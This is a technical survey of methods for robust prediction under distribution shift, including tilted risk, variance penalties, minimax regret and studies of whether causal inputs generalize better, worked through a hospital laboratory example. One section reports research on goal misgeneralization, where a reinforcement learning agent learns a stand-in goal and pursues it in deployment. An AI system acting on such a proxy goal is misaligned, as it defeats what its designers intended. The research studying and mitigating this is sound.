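The bound is useless in the network with log-normal noise. The tilted risk there contains the mean of exp(tb²s), which is infinite for every positive t unless b is 0, because the exponential grows faster than the probability of large s declines. So every predictor that uses the laboratory reading has an infinite tilted risk. The best weight is 0.548 at t = 0 but 0 at t = 0.001, and no value of t gives a moderate degree of caution. The superquantile avoids this problem because it is finite whenever the mean of s is finite.

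The average of exp(tb²s) over a finite number of training hospitals is finite, so a developer would not notice the problem. As t grows, the weight approaches the minimax weight for the noisiest training hospital. But for a fixed t, the weight goes to 0 as the number of training hospitals grows without limit, because ever noisier hospitals enter the sample. The same t can therefore produce different degrees of caution in samples of different sizes.

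*Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) bounds the difference between the tilted training risk and the true mean risk, but its main results cover only negative tilts. They therefore do not help a hospital network that needs a positive tilt to guard against noisy instruments. With a negative tilt and a nonnegative loss, exp(t × loss) lies between 0 and 1, so no single loss can dominate and the bounds can allow heavy-tailed losses. The bounds require the mean of loss^(1 + ε) to be bounded for some ε between 0 and 1. If the tilt shrinks at a suitable rate as the number n of examples grows, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−ε/(1+ε)), which is 1/√n at best.

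### Tilting over patients or over hospitals

Li and colleagues' basic method applies the formula to the losses of single training examples. They also describe a version with two tilts, one over the examples within each group and one over the groups. If the tilt within groups approaches zero, the method averages the losses within each group and tilts only over groups. This version corresponds to a criterion over domains.

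The difference matters because a patient can have a large loss in an ordinary hospital, because the illness is hard to predict or somebody recorded the outcome wrongly. Tilting over patients gives such cases more weight, whereas tilting over hospitals first averages them with the hospital's other patients. If the noise in the three-variable example is normal, the mean of exp(t × squared error) in a hospital with risk R is 1/√(1 − 2tR) for t below 1/(2R), and infinite otherwise. The causal predictor has risk 2 in every hospital, so its hospital-level tilted risk is 2 at every t, but its patient-level tilted risk is infinite once t reaches 0.25.

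The effect of tilting also depends on how the data are batched. Yıldırım, Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, point out that when each training step uses a single example, the logarithm and the exponential cancel and the tilt has no effect. For the same reason, tilting over hospitals does nothing if every batch comes from one hospital. They restore the effect by removing the logarithm, but with a positive tilt the gradients can then explode, so they had to lower the learning rate.

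### Variance penalties

A third approach penalizes differences between the training risks. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed V-REx, which minimizes

**(mean of the training risks) + λ × (variance of the training risks).**

Their paper adds β times the variance to the sum of the m risks, so β equals mλ. At λ = 0 the method minimizes the average training risk, and as λ goes to infinity it equalizes the training risks if some available predictor can make them equal.

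Krueger and colleagues arrived at this penalty by extending Group DRO, which guards against every mixture of the training domains with non-negative weights. Their first method, minimax risk extrapolation, also allows negative weights down to a set limit, as does the extrapolating adversary in Rosenfeld and colleagues' game. With training hospitals at s = 0.5 and s = 1.5 and a limit of −1, the worst combination puts weight 2 on the noisier hospital and −1 on the quieter one. This equals the risk at s = 2.5, so b = 0.444. A limit of −10 gives b = 0.148, and b approaches 0 as the limit falls further. In practice, Krueger and colleagues found the variance penalty simpler, more stable and more effective.

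Both methods can worsen training performance by design. When b falls from the least-squares value of 0.667 to 0.444, the risk rises from 0.44 to 0.72 in the quieter training hospital and from 0.89 to 0.91 in the noisier one. The developer accepts higher risk in both hospitals to narrow the gap between them, so that the risk will grow more slowly if a new hospital is noisier still.

V-REx, which minimizes the mean of the training risks plus λ times their variance, is closely related to the version of EQRM that fits a normal distribution to those risks and minimizes their mean plus z standard deviations. For a fixed predictor, the two objectives are equal when z is λ times the standard deviation. Eastwood and colleagues state this relation in terms of β. The two methods choose the same predictor when z is twice that value, because a 1% change in the standard deviation changes the variance by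 about 2%. The table shows the matching values in the log-normal network, using the true mean and variance of the risks.

| V-REx penalty λ | Weight b | Matching z | Matching level α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.393 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.231 | 2.31 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.119 | 6.10 | above 0.999999999 |

A given λ thus has no fixed interpretation as a probability, and its effect also depends on the units of the loss. If a developer rescales the loss so that every squared error is ten times larger, λ must be ten times smaller to give an equivalent predictor, while α can stay the same. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) slightly change V-REx's penalty to give it a firmer theoretical basis, and they derive a scheme for tuning its strength.

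Krueger and colleagues also prove that equal risks can identify the causal coefficients in a linear model. Their theorem requires three interventions on each input, each fixing it at a different value. If a predictor has the wrong coefficients, its risks can be equal only if these values all satisfy a particular quadratic equation. A quadratic equation has at most two solutions, so no such predictor can have equal risks at all three values.

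On Colored MNIST, V-REx had the same tuning problem as IRM. It reached 68.7% test accuracy with the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had used for IRM. On the DomainBed version, where Krueger and colleagues tuned it on the training domains, it reached only 52.1%, about the same as ERM.

V-REx works badly when some domains are inherently noisier than others. In the earlier hospital example, the outcome's noise has variance 2 and the reading's noise has variance 0.5 in hospital A, while both variances are 20 in hospital B. No predictor has the same risk in both hospitals. A very strong penalty leads to b = 0.48, where the difference in risk is smallest, although the best weights are 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that V-REx cannot distinguish a poor fit from unavoidable noise. In their linear simulations with this kind of noise, IRM succeeded and V-REx did poorly.

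### Perturbations of a single input

The choice between average, quantile and worst case also arises within one domain, when small changes to an input may alter the prediction. Adversarial training guards against the most damaging change of a given size to each training input, which makes a classifier harder to attack but usually less accurate on unmodified inputs. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) replaces the worst change with a quantile. Its method draws random perturbations of each input and counts an error only if the classifier is wrong on more than a share ρ of them. For a general loss, it takes the 1 − ρ quantile of the loss over each input's perturbations and averages these quantiles over the inputs.

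Their main result concerns two classes whose inputs are normally distributed around opposite means in d dimensions, with perturbations drawn uniformly from a ball. For any fixed ρ above 0, the best linear classifier's error exceeds the lowest possible error without perturbations by a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, but the gap does not shrink at ρ = 0, where every perturbation counts.

Only the part of a perturbation that points from one class towards the other does harm, and in high dimensions a random perturbation is almost perpendicular to that direction. With 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a small colour photograph, an attacker can move the input towards the other class by the ball's full radius, while 99% of random perturbations move it by less than about 4% of the radius.

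In practice, Robey and colleagues minimize the superquantile over perturbations because it is the tightest convex upper bound on the quantile. They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The table shows accuracy in percent. DALE was the strongest of the five adversarial training methods they tested.

| Method | Unmodified images | Correct under at least 99% of random perturbations | Under attack |
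|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.4 | 79.2 | 1.3 |
| Tilted loss | 93.2 | 76.5 | 8.9 |
| Adversarial training (DALE) | 84.8 | 82.9 | 50.0 |
| Probabilistically robust learning | 93.8 | 88.6 | 0.7 |

The new method did what it was designed to do with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but it gave no protection against an attacker. It therefore suits random disturbances, such as sensor noise, and should not replace adversarial training where someone wants the classifier to fail.

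Robey and colleagues also showed that for some problems, robustness to most perturbations requires far less data than robustness to all of them. In *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023) found that this advantage is not general. For every ρ below 1, they construct a set of classifiers that is easy to learn from in the ordinary sense. But under the probabilistic criterion, no method that must choose a classifier from the set can reliably find a nearly optimal one, however many examples it receives. If the loss varies smoothly with the share of harmful perturbations instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at ρ, minimizing its average on the training data works for every set of classifiers that is learnable in the ordinary sense.

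### The worst observed domain or equal risks

With a finite number of training domains, the superquantile and the tilted risk never exceed the highest training risk. At their most cautious settings, they therefore lead to the same predictor as Group DRO. The objectives of V-REx and EQRM with smoothing exceed it when the training risks differ and the setting is cautious enough. As the setting becomes more cautious, these objectives grow without bound unless the risks are equal, so in the limit both methods equalize the risks where possible.

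The difference comes from what a method assumes about the risks beyond those it has observed. If one fits a normal distribution to the training risks, all three criteria grow without bound unless the risks are equal:

| Criterion | Limit on the observed risks | Value on a fitted normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile | Highest training risk | mean + z × standard deviation |
| Superquantile | Highest training risk | mean + k × standard deviation |
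| Tilted risk | Highest training risk | mean + (t/2) × variance |

Here k is the average of a standard normal variable above its α-quantile, about 1.75 at α = 0.9. The last row shows that V-REx is the tilted risk of a fitted normal distribution, with t = 2λ. The ten-hospital network shows how much the fitted distribution matters:

| Tilt t | Weight b, observed risks | Weight b, fitted normal distribution (V-REx) |
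|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.513 | 0.513 |
| 1 | 0.367 | 0.396 |
| 10 | 0.198 | 0.243 |
| 100 | 0.167 | 0.127 |
| 1,000 | 0.167 | 0.062 |

At moderate tilts, V-REx is less cautious than the predictor based on the observed risks. At high tilts, the weight based on the observed risks stops at 0.167, the minimax weight for the noisiest training hospital, while V-REx continues towards the causal predictor. At t = 1,000, V-REx has a risk of 1.76 in a hospital with s = 1 and 2.15 in one with s = 100, while the predictor based on the observed risks has 1.42 and 4.17. Only a method that equalises the risks in the limit can recover the causal predictor from these ten hospitals, and it does so because the causal predictor is the best of those with the same risk in all ten.

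## Minimizing the worst regret instead of the worst risk

As with hospitals A and B, a domain where every predictor does badly can determine the minimax-risk predictor. Poor record-keeping alone can cause this. Suppose a quiet hospital has s = 1 and a noisy one has s = 10, and errors in recording the outcome at the quiet hospital add 5 to every predictor's risk there. The quiet hospital now has the higher risk for every weight below 0.745, so the minimax-risk predictor uses that hospital's best weight, b = 2/3. The recording errors at the quiet hospital thus raise the risk at the noisy one from 1.67, the lowest possible there, to 4.67.

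The regret rule avoids this by subtracting the lowest risk achievable in a domain from the predictor's risk there. Leonard Savage proposed it in 1951 as an alternative to Abraham Wald's rule, which judges a decision by its worst outcome. At the quiet hospital, the clerks' mistakes add 5 to both the predictor's risk and the lowest achievable risk, so the subtraction removes them. Minimax regret gives b = 1/3 and a regret of 0.33 in both hospitals, with or without the mistakes.

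Freni and colleagues show that this cancellation holds generally for squared error. If the allowed predictors include the best one for each domain, the regret in a domain is the mean squared difference between the outputs of the chosen predictor and the best one, so it doesn't depend on the unpredictable noise in the outcome.

### The regret solution in the hospital example

Subtracting the lowest possible risk, 2s/(2 + s), from the risk formula leaves a regret of

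**(2 + s)(b − 2/(2 + s))².**

Suppose s can lie anywhere between 0 and S. For a fixed b, the regret is then highest at one end of the range. At s = 0 the predictor makes too little use of a perfect reading, and at s = S it may rely too much on a poor one. The largest regret is lowest when the regrets at the two ends are equal, which happens at

**b = √(2/(2 + S)).**

This weight is the square root of the minimax-risk weight, so it is larger whenever S is above 0. At S = 10, it is 0.408 and has a worst regret of 0.70. The minimax-risk weight is 0.167 and has a worst regret of 1.39, at s = 0.

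| Noise limit S | Minimax-risk weight | Worst regret | Highest risk | Minimax-regret weight | Worst regret | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.89 | 1.33 | 0.577 | 0.36 | 1.69 |
| 10 | 0.167 | 1.39 | 1.67 | 0.408 | 0.70 | 2.37 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 1.92 | 1.96 | 0.140 | 1.48 | 3.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 0.045 | 1.83 | 3.82 |

The minimax-regret predictor lowers the worst regret but raises the risk in the noisiest hospitals. At S = 10, its risk is 2.37, compared with 2.00 for the causal predictor. A developer who has promised every hospital a risk of at most 2 therefore can't use it.

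Both weights approach 0 as S grows, but the regret weight shrinks much more slowly. The weight falls to 0.1 at S = 18 under minimax risk and at S = 198 under minimax regret. If s has no limit, every predictor with b above 0 has unbounded regret, because its risk grows without limit while the lowest possible risk never exceeds 2. The causal predictor's regret is at most 2, so both rules choose it. Minimax regret is therefore less cautious than minimax risk only when shifts are bounded.

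The regret weight also depends on the quietest hospital. If the range of s changes from 0–10 to 1–10, the regret weight falls from 0.408 to 0.333 and the worst regret from 0.70 to 0.33, while the minimax-risk weight stays at 0.167. An engineer must therefore specify the least noise an instrument can have as well as the most. Including a hospital with perfect instruments, which probably does not exist, can make the regret weight too large, just as including an implausibly noisy hospital can make the minimax-risk weight too small.

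Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, compare the two rules when each possible test distribution is a reweighting of the training distribution. They show that minimizing the worst risk does not guarantee a small regret under every reweighting, but that minimizing the worst regret does under suitable conditions.

### Random forests

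A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which divides the inputs into regions and predicts a constant in each region. Freni and colleagues grow the trees in the usual way and then reset the constants to minimize the highest risk over the training domains. The risk can be the squared error, the regret, or the negative reward, which is the squared error minus the error of always predicting zero. For a given domain, the three differ only by a constant, so the same convex optimization handles all of them.

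A predictor's largest regret over all mixtures of the training domains equals its largest regret over the training domains. Group DRO has the same guarantee for risk, and the proof for regret adds one step. A single predictor must be used for the whole mixture, so the lowest possible risk on the mixture is at least the average of the lowest possible risks on its parts. The regret on the mixture is therefore at most the average of the regrets on its parts. With b = 1/3, for example, the regret is 0.33 at s = 1 and at s = 10, but 0.03 on an equal mixture of the two. The guarantee does not extend beyond mixtures of the training domains, and at s = 100 the same predictor has a regret of 10.04.

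If the inputs have the same distribution in every domain, the guarantee also covers any new domain whose best predictor is a weighted average of the training domains' best predictors, provided that the allowed predictors include these averages. This holds for regret however noisy the new domain's outcome is, but it can fail for squared error because a noisier outcome raises every predictor's risk. The stronger guarantee does not apply to the hospital example, because the spread of the readings changes with s.

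The main simulations use squared error. In one simulation with three domains, an ordinary forest had a highest risk of 24.88 and a pooled risk of 12.82. Resetting the constants lowered the highest risk to 16.75, close to the best possible value of 16.58, and raised the pooled risk to 13.65. When all domains were identical, the adjusted forest did about as well as the ordinary one.

Freni and colleagues also trained and scored the methods on regret in simulations. When the distribution of the inputs varied between domains, the adjusted forest had the lowest worst regret. When the distribution was the same in every domain, the adjusted forest beat the ordinary one only with five or more domains. It then did about as well as magging, an older method that takes a weighted average of predictors trained separately in each domain.

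Their real data are house prices in 25 Californian counties, which they split into five groups of neighbouring counties. They trained on four groups and tested on the fifth. The table shows the mean squared error in the worst test county.

| Test group | Ordinary forest | Minimax squared error | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1.269 | 1.180 | 1.452 |
| II | 0.525 | 0.653 | 0.403 |
| III | 0.765 | 0.586 | 0.946 |
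| IV | 0.785 | 0.758 | 0.839 |
| V | 0.508 | 0.490 | 0.546 |

The squared-error version beat the ordinary forest in four groups, and the regret version in only one. This comparison favours the squared-error version, because it minimizes the quantity being scored. The regret version had the lowest error of all nine methods in the study in Group II, where county prices are relatively easy to predict. Freni and colleagues suggest that such counties have little influence on the worst squared error, which may explain why the squared-error version did badly there. This fits Savage's argument for regret, but the evidence comes from only one group of five counties.

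### An agent that learns the wrong goal

The largest test of minimax regret comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The agent can suffer from goal misgeneralization, which means it learns a stand-in goal that matched the true goal in training and then competently pursues it when the two differ. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that earns a reward for finding cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, the mouse may learn to go to the corner and ignore the cheese.

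Each maze, or level, is a domain. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its return is the total reward, with later rewards discounted. The agent's regret in a level is the highest expected return that any policy could achieve there minus the agent's own expected return. A level is "telling" if some policy that is optimal for the stand-in goal falls more than C short of the best return under the true goal. In all other levels, every policy that is optimal for the stand-in goal is also optimal for the true one. The share of telling levels is α in training and β in deployment.

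Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove one theorem about ordinary training, which maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels, and another about minimax expected regret. Both theorems allow for training that only comes within ε of the best possible value.

- **Average return.** Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1. If α is at most ε, some policy within ε of the best average return in training pursues the stand-in goal perfectly. In deployment it falls short of the best true return by more than βC. Such a policy passes as nearly optimal because failing in every telling level costs it at most α in training.
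- **Minimax expected regret.** Every policy within ε of the lowest possible worst regret also comes within ε of the best return in deployment, whatever the value of β.

The second theorem has a short proof. The agent can see the whole maze, so one policy can act optimally in every level, which makes the lowest possible worst regret zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in any mix of levels.

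A predictor in the hospital example cannot observe s, so its worst regret at S = 10 cannot fall below 0.70. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for such cases, under which the shortfall in deployment can be as large as ε plus the difference between the lowest possible worst regret and the regret unavoidable in deployment. For a network where every hospital has s = 1, that difference is 0.70. The predictor with b = 0.408 falls short by only 0.20, but reducing this further would not lower the worst regret, which occurs elsewhere. If the predictor could infer s from a batch of readings, as in Blanchard and colleagues' method, the stronger guarantee would apply.

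The experiments used three tasks in mazes of 13 by 13 squares:

| Task | True goal | Stand-in goal | Telling levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | Cheese elsewhere |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart |
| Keys and chests | Open chests, using one key for each | Collect keys as well | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 and 10 |

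Ordinary training drew levels at random from a mix in which a fraction α were telling levels. The regret-based methods drew from the same mix, but stored the levels with the highest estimated regret and trained on those. Robust prioritized level replay can only reuse levels it has drawn, while ACCEL also makes small random edits to stored levels and keeps the new versions if their regret is high.

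In the corner and keys tasks, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal unless about 10% of the training levels were telling. In the dish task, 1% was enough. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1% in the corner task, and some succeeded at lower shares. When ACCEL was given exact regrets, computed by solving each maze, it was robust in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. In the dish task, extending ordinary training to 1,500 million steps helped when 0.1% of levels were telling, but at lower shares the agents still did worse than most regret-based agents did after 200 million.

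These thresholds depend on the agent's design. In the dish task, the agent's input contained the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once, which made the stand-in goal easier to learn. When each position appeared once, ordinary training was also fairly robust, even with few levels that distinguished the two goals.

The regret-based methods had trouble when telling levels were very rare, because they could not store levels they had never encountered. When the training mix contained no telling levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could turn ordinary levels into telling ones. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in telling levels. A hospital network would similarly need reliable outcome data from its unusual hospitals.

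Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried selecting the levels with the lowest return instead of the highest regret. In the corner task, walls then cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 80% of the stored levels, compared with 18% of ordinary randomly generated levels. The agents did badly even in ordinary mazes, because they could learn nothing from impossible ones. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues had described the same problem in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). They prove that minimax regret avoids it when outcomes divide clearly into successes and failures. If some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, minimax regret chooses such a policy.

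### Estimating the best achievable risk

Minimax regret requires knowing the lowest possible risk in each domain, as well as the set of domains. In the hospital example, we can calculate this baseline from a formula, but usually we have to estimate it from data.

An error in the baseline does no harm if it is the same in every domain, because it changes all the regrets equally. If no baseline is wrong by more than δ, the chosen predictor's worst regret is at most 2δ above the lowest possible. Suppose there are two hospitals, with s = 1 and s = 10, and an analyst underestimates the lowest possible risk in the noisy one by 0.5. The weight falls from 0.333 to 0.236, and the worst regret rises from 0.33 to 0.56. If the analyst underestimates it by 0.75 or more, the weight falls to 0.167, the same as if the analyst had minimized the worst risk instead.

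Freni and colleagues estimate the baseline by fitting a separate tree in each domain and measuring its error on the same data. This probably makes the baseline too low, especially in small domains, where a tree can fit the noise. The problem disappears with enough data. For trees with fixed regions, they prove that the constants chosen to minimize the worst regret converge to the right solutions as every domain's sample grows. The bound on the estimation error is twice as large as for squared error, a modest increase that comes from having to estimate the baseline too.

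The baseline is harder to obtain in reinforcement learning, because finding the best return means solving the level. Dennis and colleagues train a second agent and estimate regret as the difference between the two agents' returns. If both agents fail, the estimate is zero, whether the level is impossible or just too hard for them so far.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' practical estimate of regret uses the highest return the agent has ever achieved in a level as its baseline. In the keys task, chests are scarce in the informative levels, so the agent seldom earned a high return there by chance. The estimate was therefore small even though the agent's true regret was large. ACCEL did worse than ordinary training with this estimate but succeeded with exact regrets, so the problem was the baseline rather than the regret criterion.

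For a domain without any data, the baseline has to come from a model. A developer with training hospitals at s = 0.5 and s = 1.5 who wants to prepare for s = 10 needs a model of how the readings arise even to calculate the risk there. In the hospital example, the same model also gives the lowest possible risk. The objection is more serious when domains are known only through small samples, because errors in the baselines may be as large as the differences in regret between predictors.

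## Are real shifts large enough to repay caution?

The cautious criteria all reduce a predictor's reliance on inputs such as the laboratory reading, which helps only in hospitals whose readings are noisy enough. In the three-variable example, a predictor with weight b on the reading does worse than the causal predictor only where s exceeds 4/b − 2. This break-even point is s = 4 for the least-squares predictor. Most of the evidence on whether real shifts go that far comes from tabular data about people, because researchers can sort inputs such as age or blood pressure into causes and effects of the outcome, which they can't do with the pixels of a photograph.

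### Causes against all inputs on sixteen tasks

The largest test is in Nastl and Hardt's *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024). For each of 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, they trained models on some domains and tested them on others. The table shows six of the tasks, with the number of inputs in each of three nested sets.

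| Task | Domains differ in | All inputs | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | US region | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | Education level | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting | US region | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Diabetes | Race | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Hypertension | Body mass index | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Long stay in intensive care | Insurance type | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

An input counted as causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the input. For diabetes, the four causal inputs were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. The arguably causal set added inputs whose influence is plausible but uncertain, or may run both ways. It included obesity and diet, because people change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure and heart disease were classed as effects of diabetes.

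Nastl and Hardt trained 42,000 models with more than 20 methods, including tree ensembles, neural networks, Group DRO and IRM. They selected models only by accuracy in the training domains. On all 16 tasks, models that used all the inputs had the highest accuracy both inside and outside the training domains, within error bars. Models that used the arguably causal inputs did at least as well on every task as those that used only the causal ones. On seven tasks, the models with only causal inputs did little more than predict the more common answer.

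On seven of the real tasks, accuracy fell significantly less with all inputs than with causal inputs. The causal inputs had the smaller drop only for hospital mortality, where the models predicted the majority answer for everyone. A defender of the causal predictor would have expected it to be more stable, though less accurate, as it is in the three-variable example.

In five tasks, Nastl and Hardt classified some inputs as effects of the outcome. Adding these inputs to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domains on all five, even though models using only the effects were no better than a constant guess in the training domains. On two of the tasks, the effects-only models also failed badly in the new domains.

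The result does not depend on how a few doubtful inputs were classified. Nastl and Hardt removed causal inputs one at a time, added single inputs to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of the inputs on each task. Some subsets clearly beat the full set on only one task, ASSISTments, which is to predict whether students at new schools will answer a question correctly. Those subsets all left out the skill that the question tests, although it is surely a cause of the answer. On the eight tasks with enough training domains to run them, IRM and related methods for finding stable relations never improved on ordinary models that used the arguably causal inputs.

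This is strong evidence about typical shifts, but it does not test the minimax guarantee, which concerns the worst domain in a set. Each task contributes one comparison between training and test domains, so the study samples about 16 shifts. If the causal predictor were better in 17% of domains, it would still do worse in all 16 independent comparisons about one time in twenty. In the hospital network with log-normal noise, where the least-squares predictor does worse than the causal one in 8.3% of hospitals, this would happen about one time in four. Nastl and Hardt say that their findings do not contradict the theory. They criticize its assumptions, which they consider unlikely to hold in data like these.

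They also simulated shifts of increasing size in causes, effects, hidden factors and the outcome itself. Causal inputs gave the best accuracy only when the shift was strong and affected nothing except the effects of the outcome. The three-variable example has this kind of shift, so its conditions are unusually favourable to the causal predictor.

Nastl and Hardt suggest a reason why using all the features works. They argue that if every domain is a positive reweighting of every other, the best classifier in one domain is the best in all of them. This is true if the reweighting depends only on the inputs, as when hospitals differ only in who their patients are. It need not hold when what a reading means changes between hospitals. In the three-variable example with normally distributed noise, the hospitals are all positive reweightings of one another, yet the best weight on the reading changes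 with s.

### Did the causal relations stay fixed?

The break-even calculation assumes that the mechanism for the outcome is the same everywhere. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply that this was probably not true of Nastl and Hardt's data. They examined the three tasks where using all inputs had the largest advantage: income, public health coverage and voting. Many inputs labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most between domains, while many of the other inputs had an almost constant relation to it. They conclude that either the labels were wrong or hidden factors influenced both the inputs and the outcome. In either case, Nastl and Hardt did not compare a stable predictor with an unstable one.

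The reply weakens the study as a test of the theory, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to use causal inputs. Nastl and Hardt consulted published research and a medical practitioner, and a hospital would have little more information than that. They also note that social scientists seldom expect causal effects to be universal. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California.

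The evidence in the reply is also limited because Machlanski and colleagues compare shifts one input at a time. The outcome's relation to a single cause can change while the full mechanism stays fixed. For example, if income depends on education and age in the same way everywhere, but people in one region are older, average income at each level of education will differ there.

To show when causal inputs do win, Machlanski and colleagues simulated an outcome of the form

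**outcome = (effect of one cause) + k × (contribution of the other inputs) + noise.**

In training, k was 1. A regression on all inputs was better when k was still 1 in the test domain, and a regression on the cause alone was better when k was −1. In the equation, let the noise have variance 1, and let the other inputs be independent of the cause, with a contribution of variance v. The regression on all inputs then has risk 1 + (1 − k)²v, and the regression on the cause alone has risk 1 + k²v. The two are equal at k = 1/2. Caution therefore lowers the risk once the relation falls below half its training strength, well before it reverses.

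However, the "non-causal" inputs appear in the equation that generates the outcome, so they are in fact causes, and changing k changes the mechanism. The simulation shows that leaving out an input can help when its relation to the outcome will change, but it provides no evidence that such an input will be an effect rather than a cause.

### Hidden causes that shift

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, blame hidden confounders, unrecorded factors that influence both the inputs and the outcome. State economic policy, for example, may affect both household income and the use of food stamps. When such a factor changes between domains, the outcome changes in a way its recorded causes cannot explain. Other inputs may carry information about the missing factor.

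In a variation on the three-variable example, suppose that half of the variance of N, the outcome's own noise, comes from a hidden factor H, and that a hospital records a third input, W, equal to H plus noise of variance 1. W is neither a cause nor an effect of the illness. In a training hospital where H has mean 0, the causal predictor has risk 2, and adding W with its least-squares weight of 1/2 reduces the risk to 1.5. If the mean of H is d in a new hospital, the two risks become 2 + d² and 1.5 + d²/4. At d = 2 they are 6 and 2.5. There is no break-even point here, because the causal predictor has the higher risk at every d, and the gap grows with the size of the shift.

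Reddy and colleagues (ICLR 2026) repeated the comparison of input sets on eight of the tasks. The table shows average accuracy in the new domains, in percent.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (tree ensemble) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| V-REx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

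The short list of causal inputs does worst with every method, but the arguably causal inputs do slightly better than the full set with three of the five. With XGBoost, accuracy fell between the training and new domains by 8.1 points for the arguably causal inputs, 8.2 for all inputs and 11.3 for the causal inputs. Much of the causal predictor's poor performance in these studies therefore comes from the strict definition of a cause, which excludes most of the useful inputs. A developer who drops only the inputs that are most clearly not causes loses little accuracy but, on this evidence, gains little stability.

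The evidence that hidden confounding explains the pattern is weaker. Reddy and colleagues measured four kinds of shift between domains: in the inputs X, the outcome Y, the inputs given the outcome, and the outcome given the inputs. They found all four in every dataset and took this as a sign of hidden confounding. But the three-variable example has no hidden confounder, and it would also show all four if hospitals differed in their patients' exposure as well as in s.

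One of the four measurements must also be wrong. The measure is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and for a yes-or-no outcome it cannot exceed one bit. For seven of the eight datasets, the reported shift in the outcome given the inputs is about 2. We can recover a possible value from the other three measurements with a standard identity, in which E stands for the domain:

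**I(Y; E | X) = I(Y; E) + I(X; E | Y) − I(X; E).**

For food stamps this gives 0.030 + 0.126 − 0.108 = 0.048. The result is lowest for unemployment, at 0.02, and highest for public health coverage, at 0.42. If the other three measurements are right, the relation between inputs and outcome barely changed on some tasks and changed considerably on others, so an average over the tasks combines shifts of very different sizes.

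Reddy and colleagues also present a theorem that a predictor under hidden confounding should learn each domain's own relation between inputs and outcome. The derivation uses two inequalities that, by the same identity, can both hold only if they are equalities, so the theorem covers a narrower case than they suggest. Their simulation is more persuasive. The outcome rises with the input in every simulated domain, but a regression on the pooled data gives a negative slope, and IRM, V-REx and Group DRO make a similar mistake. Adding summary statistics of each domain's inputs, such as their mean and spread, to the regression recovers the right direction.

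### Results in favour of causal inputs

Some studies of such data favour selecting or constructing inputs over using all the original ones. *CAFE* (2026) constructs new inputs using an approximate causal graph and tests this method on US census data, the source of several of Nastl and Hardt's tasks. The method kept between 91.4% and 95.2% of its original performance when models were moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. A rival method that relied on correlations did worse than the unprocessed inputs in two of these three shifts. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) selects inputs that give a low average loss and a low variance of losses across domains. The paper reports better predictions under shift than competing methods on real tabular data.

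The share of its performance that a model keeps under a shift is a poor guide to which model to use. The causal predictor in the three-variable example keeps all of its performance in every hospital, but at s = 1 its risk is three times that of the least-squares predictor. These studies show that automatically constructed inputs can be fragile and that causal knowledge can help a developer choose among them, but not that a predictor restricted to causes would have lower risk in Texas than one with every original input.

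### Shifts that training has already covered

Extra caution helps only if the deployment shift is large relative to the training domains, because least squares already becomes more cautious when the training data contain noisy readings. If the training hospitals average s = 10, least squares gives the same predictor as preparing for s = 10 would. That predictor does worse than the causal one only when s is above 22.

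Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, use this effect to explain why ERM sometimes matches methods designed for new domains. One of their simulations compares training on three domains, whose readings have noise variances from 1 to 3, with training on 30, whose variances run from 1 to 30. The outcome's noise has variance 1. Pooled least squares gives the reading a weight of 0.33 with three domains and 0.06 with 30. The break-even point rises from 5 to 32, just beyond the noisiest training domain.

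Zheng and Teng attribute the improvement to the differences between training domains, but in this model only the average noise affects least squares. They used only synthetic data, so the study explains how varied training data can make extra caution unnecessary but provides no evidence about the size of real shifts.

### Nine intensive care databases

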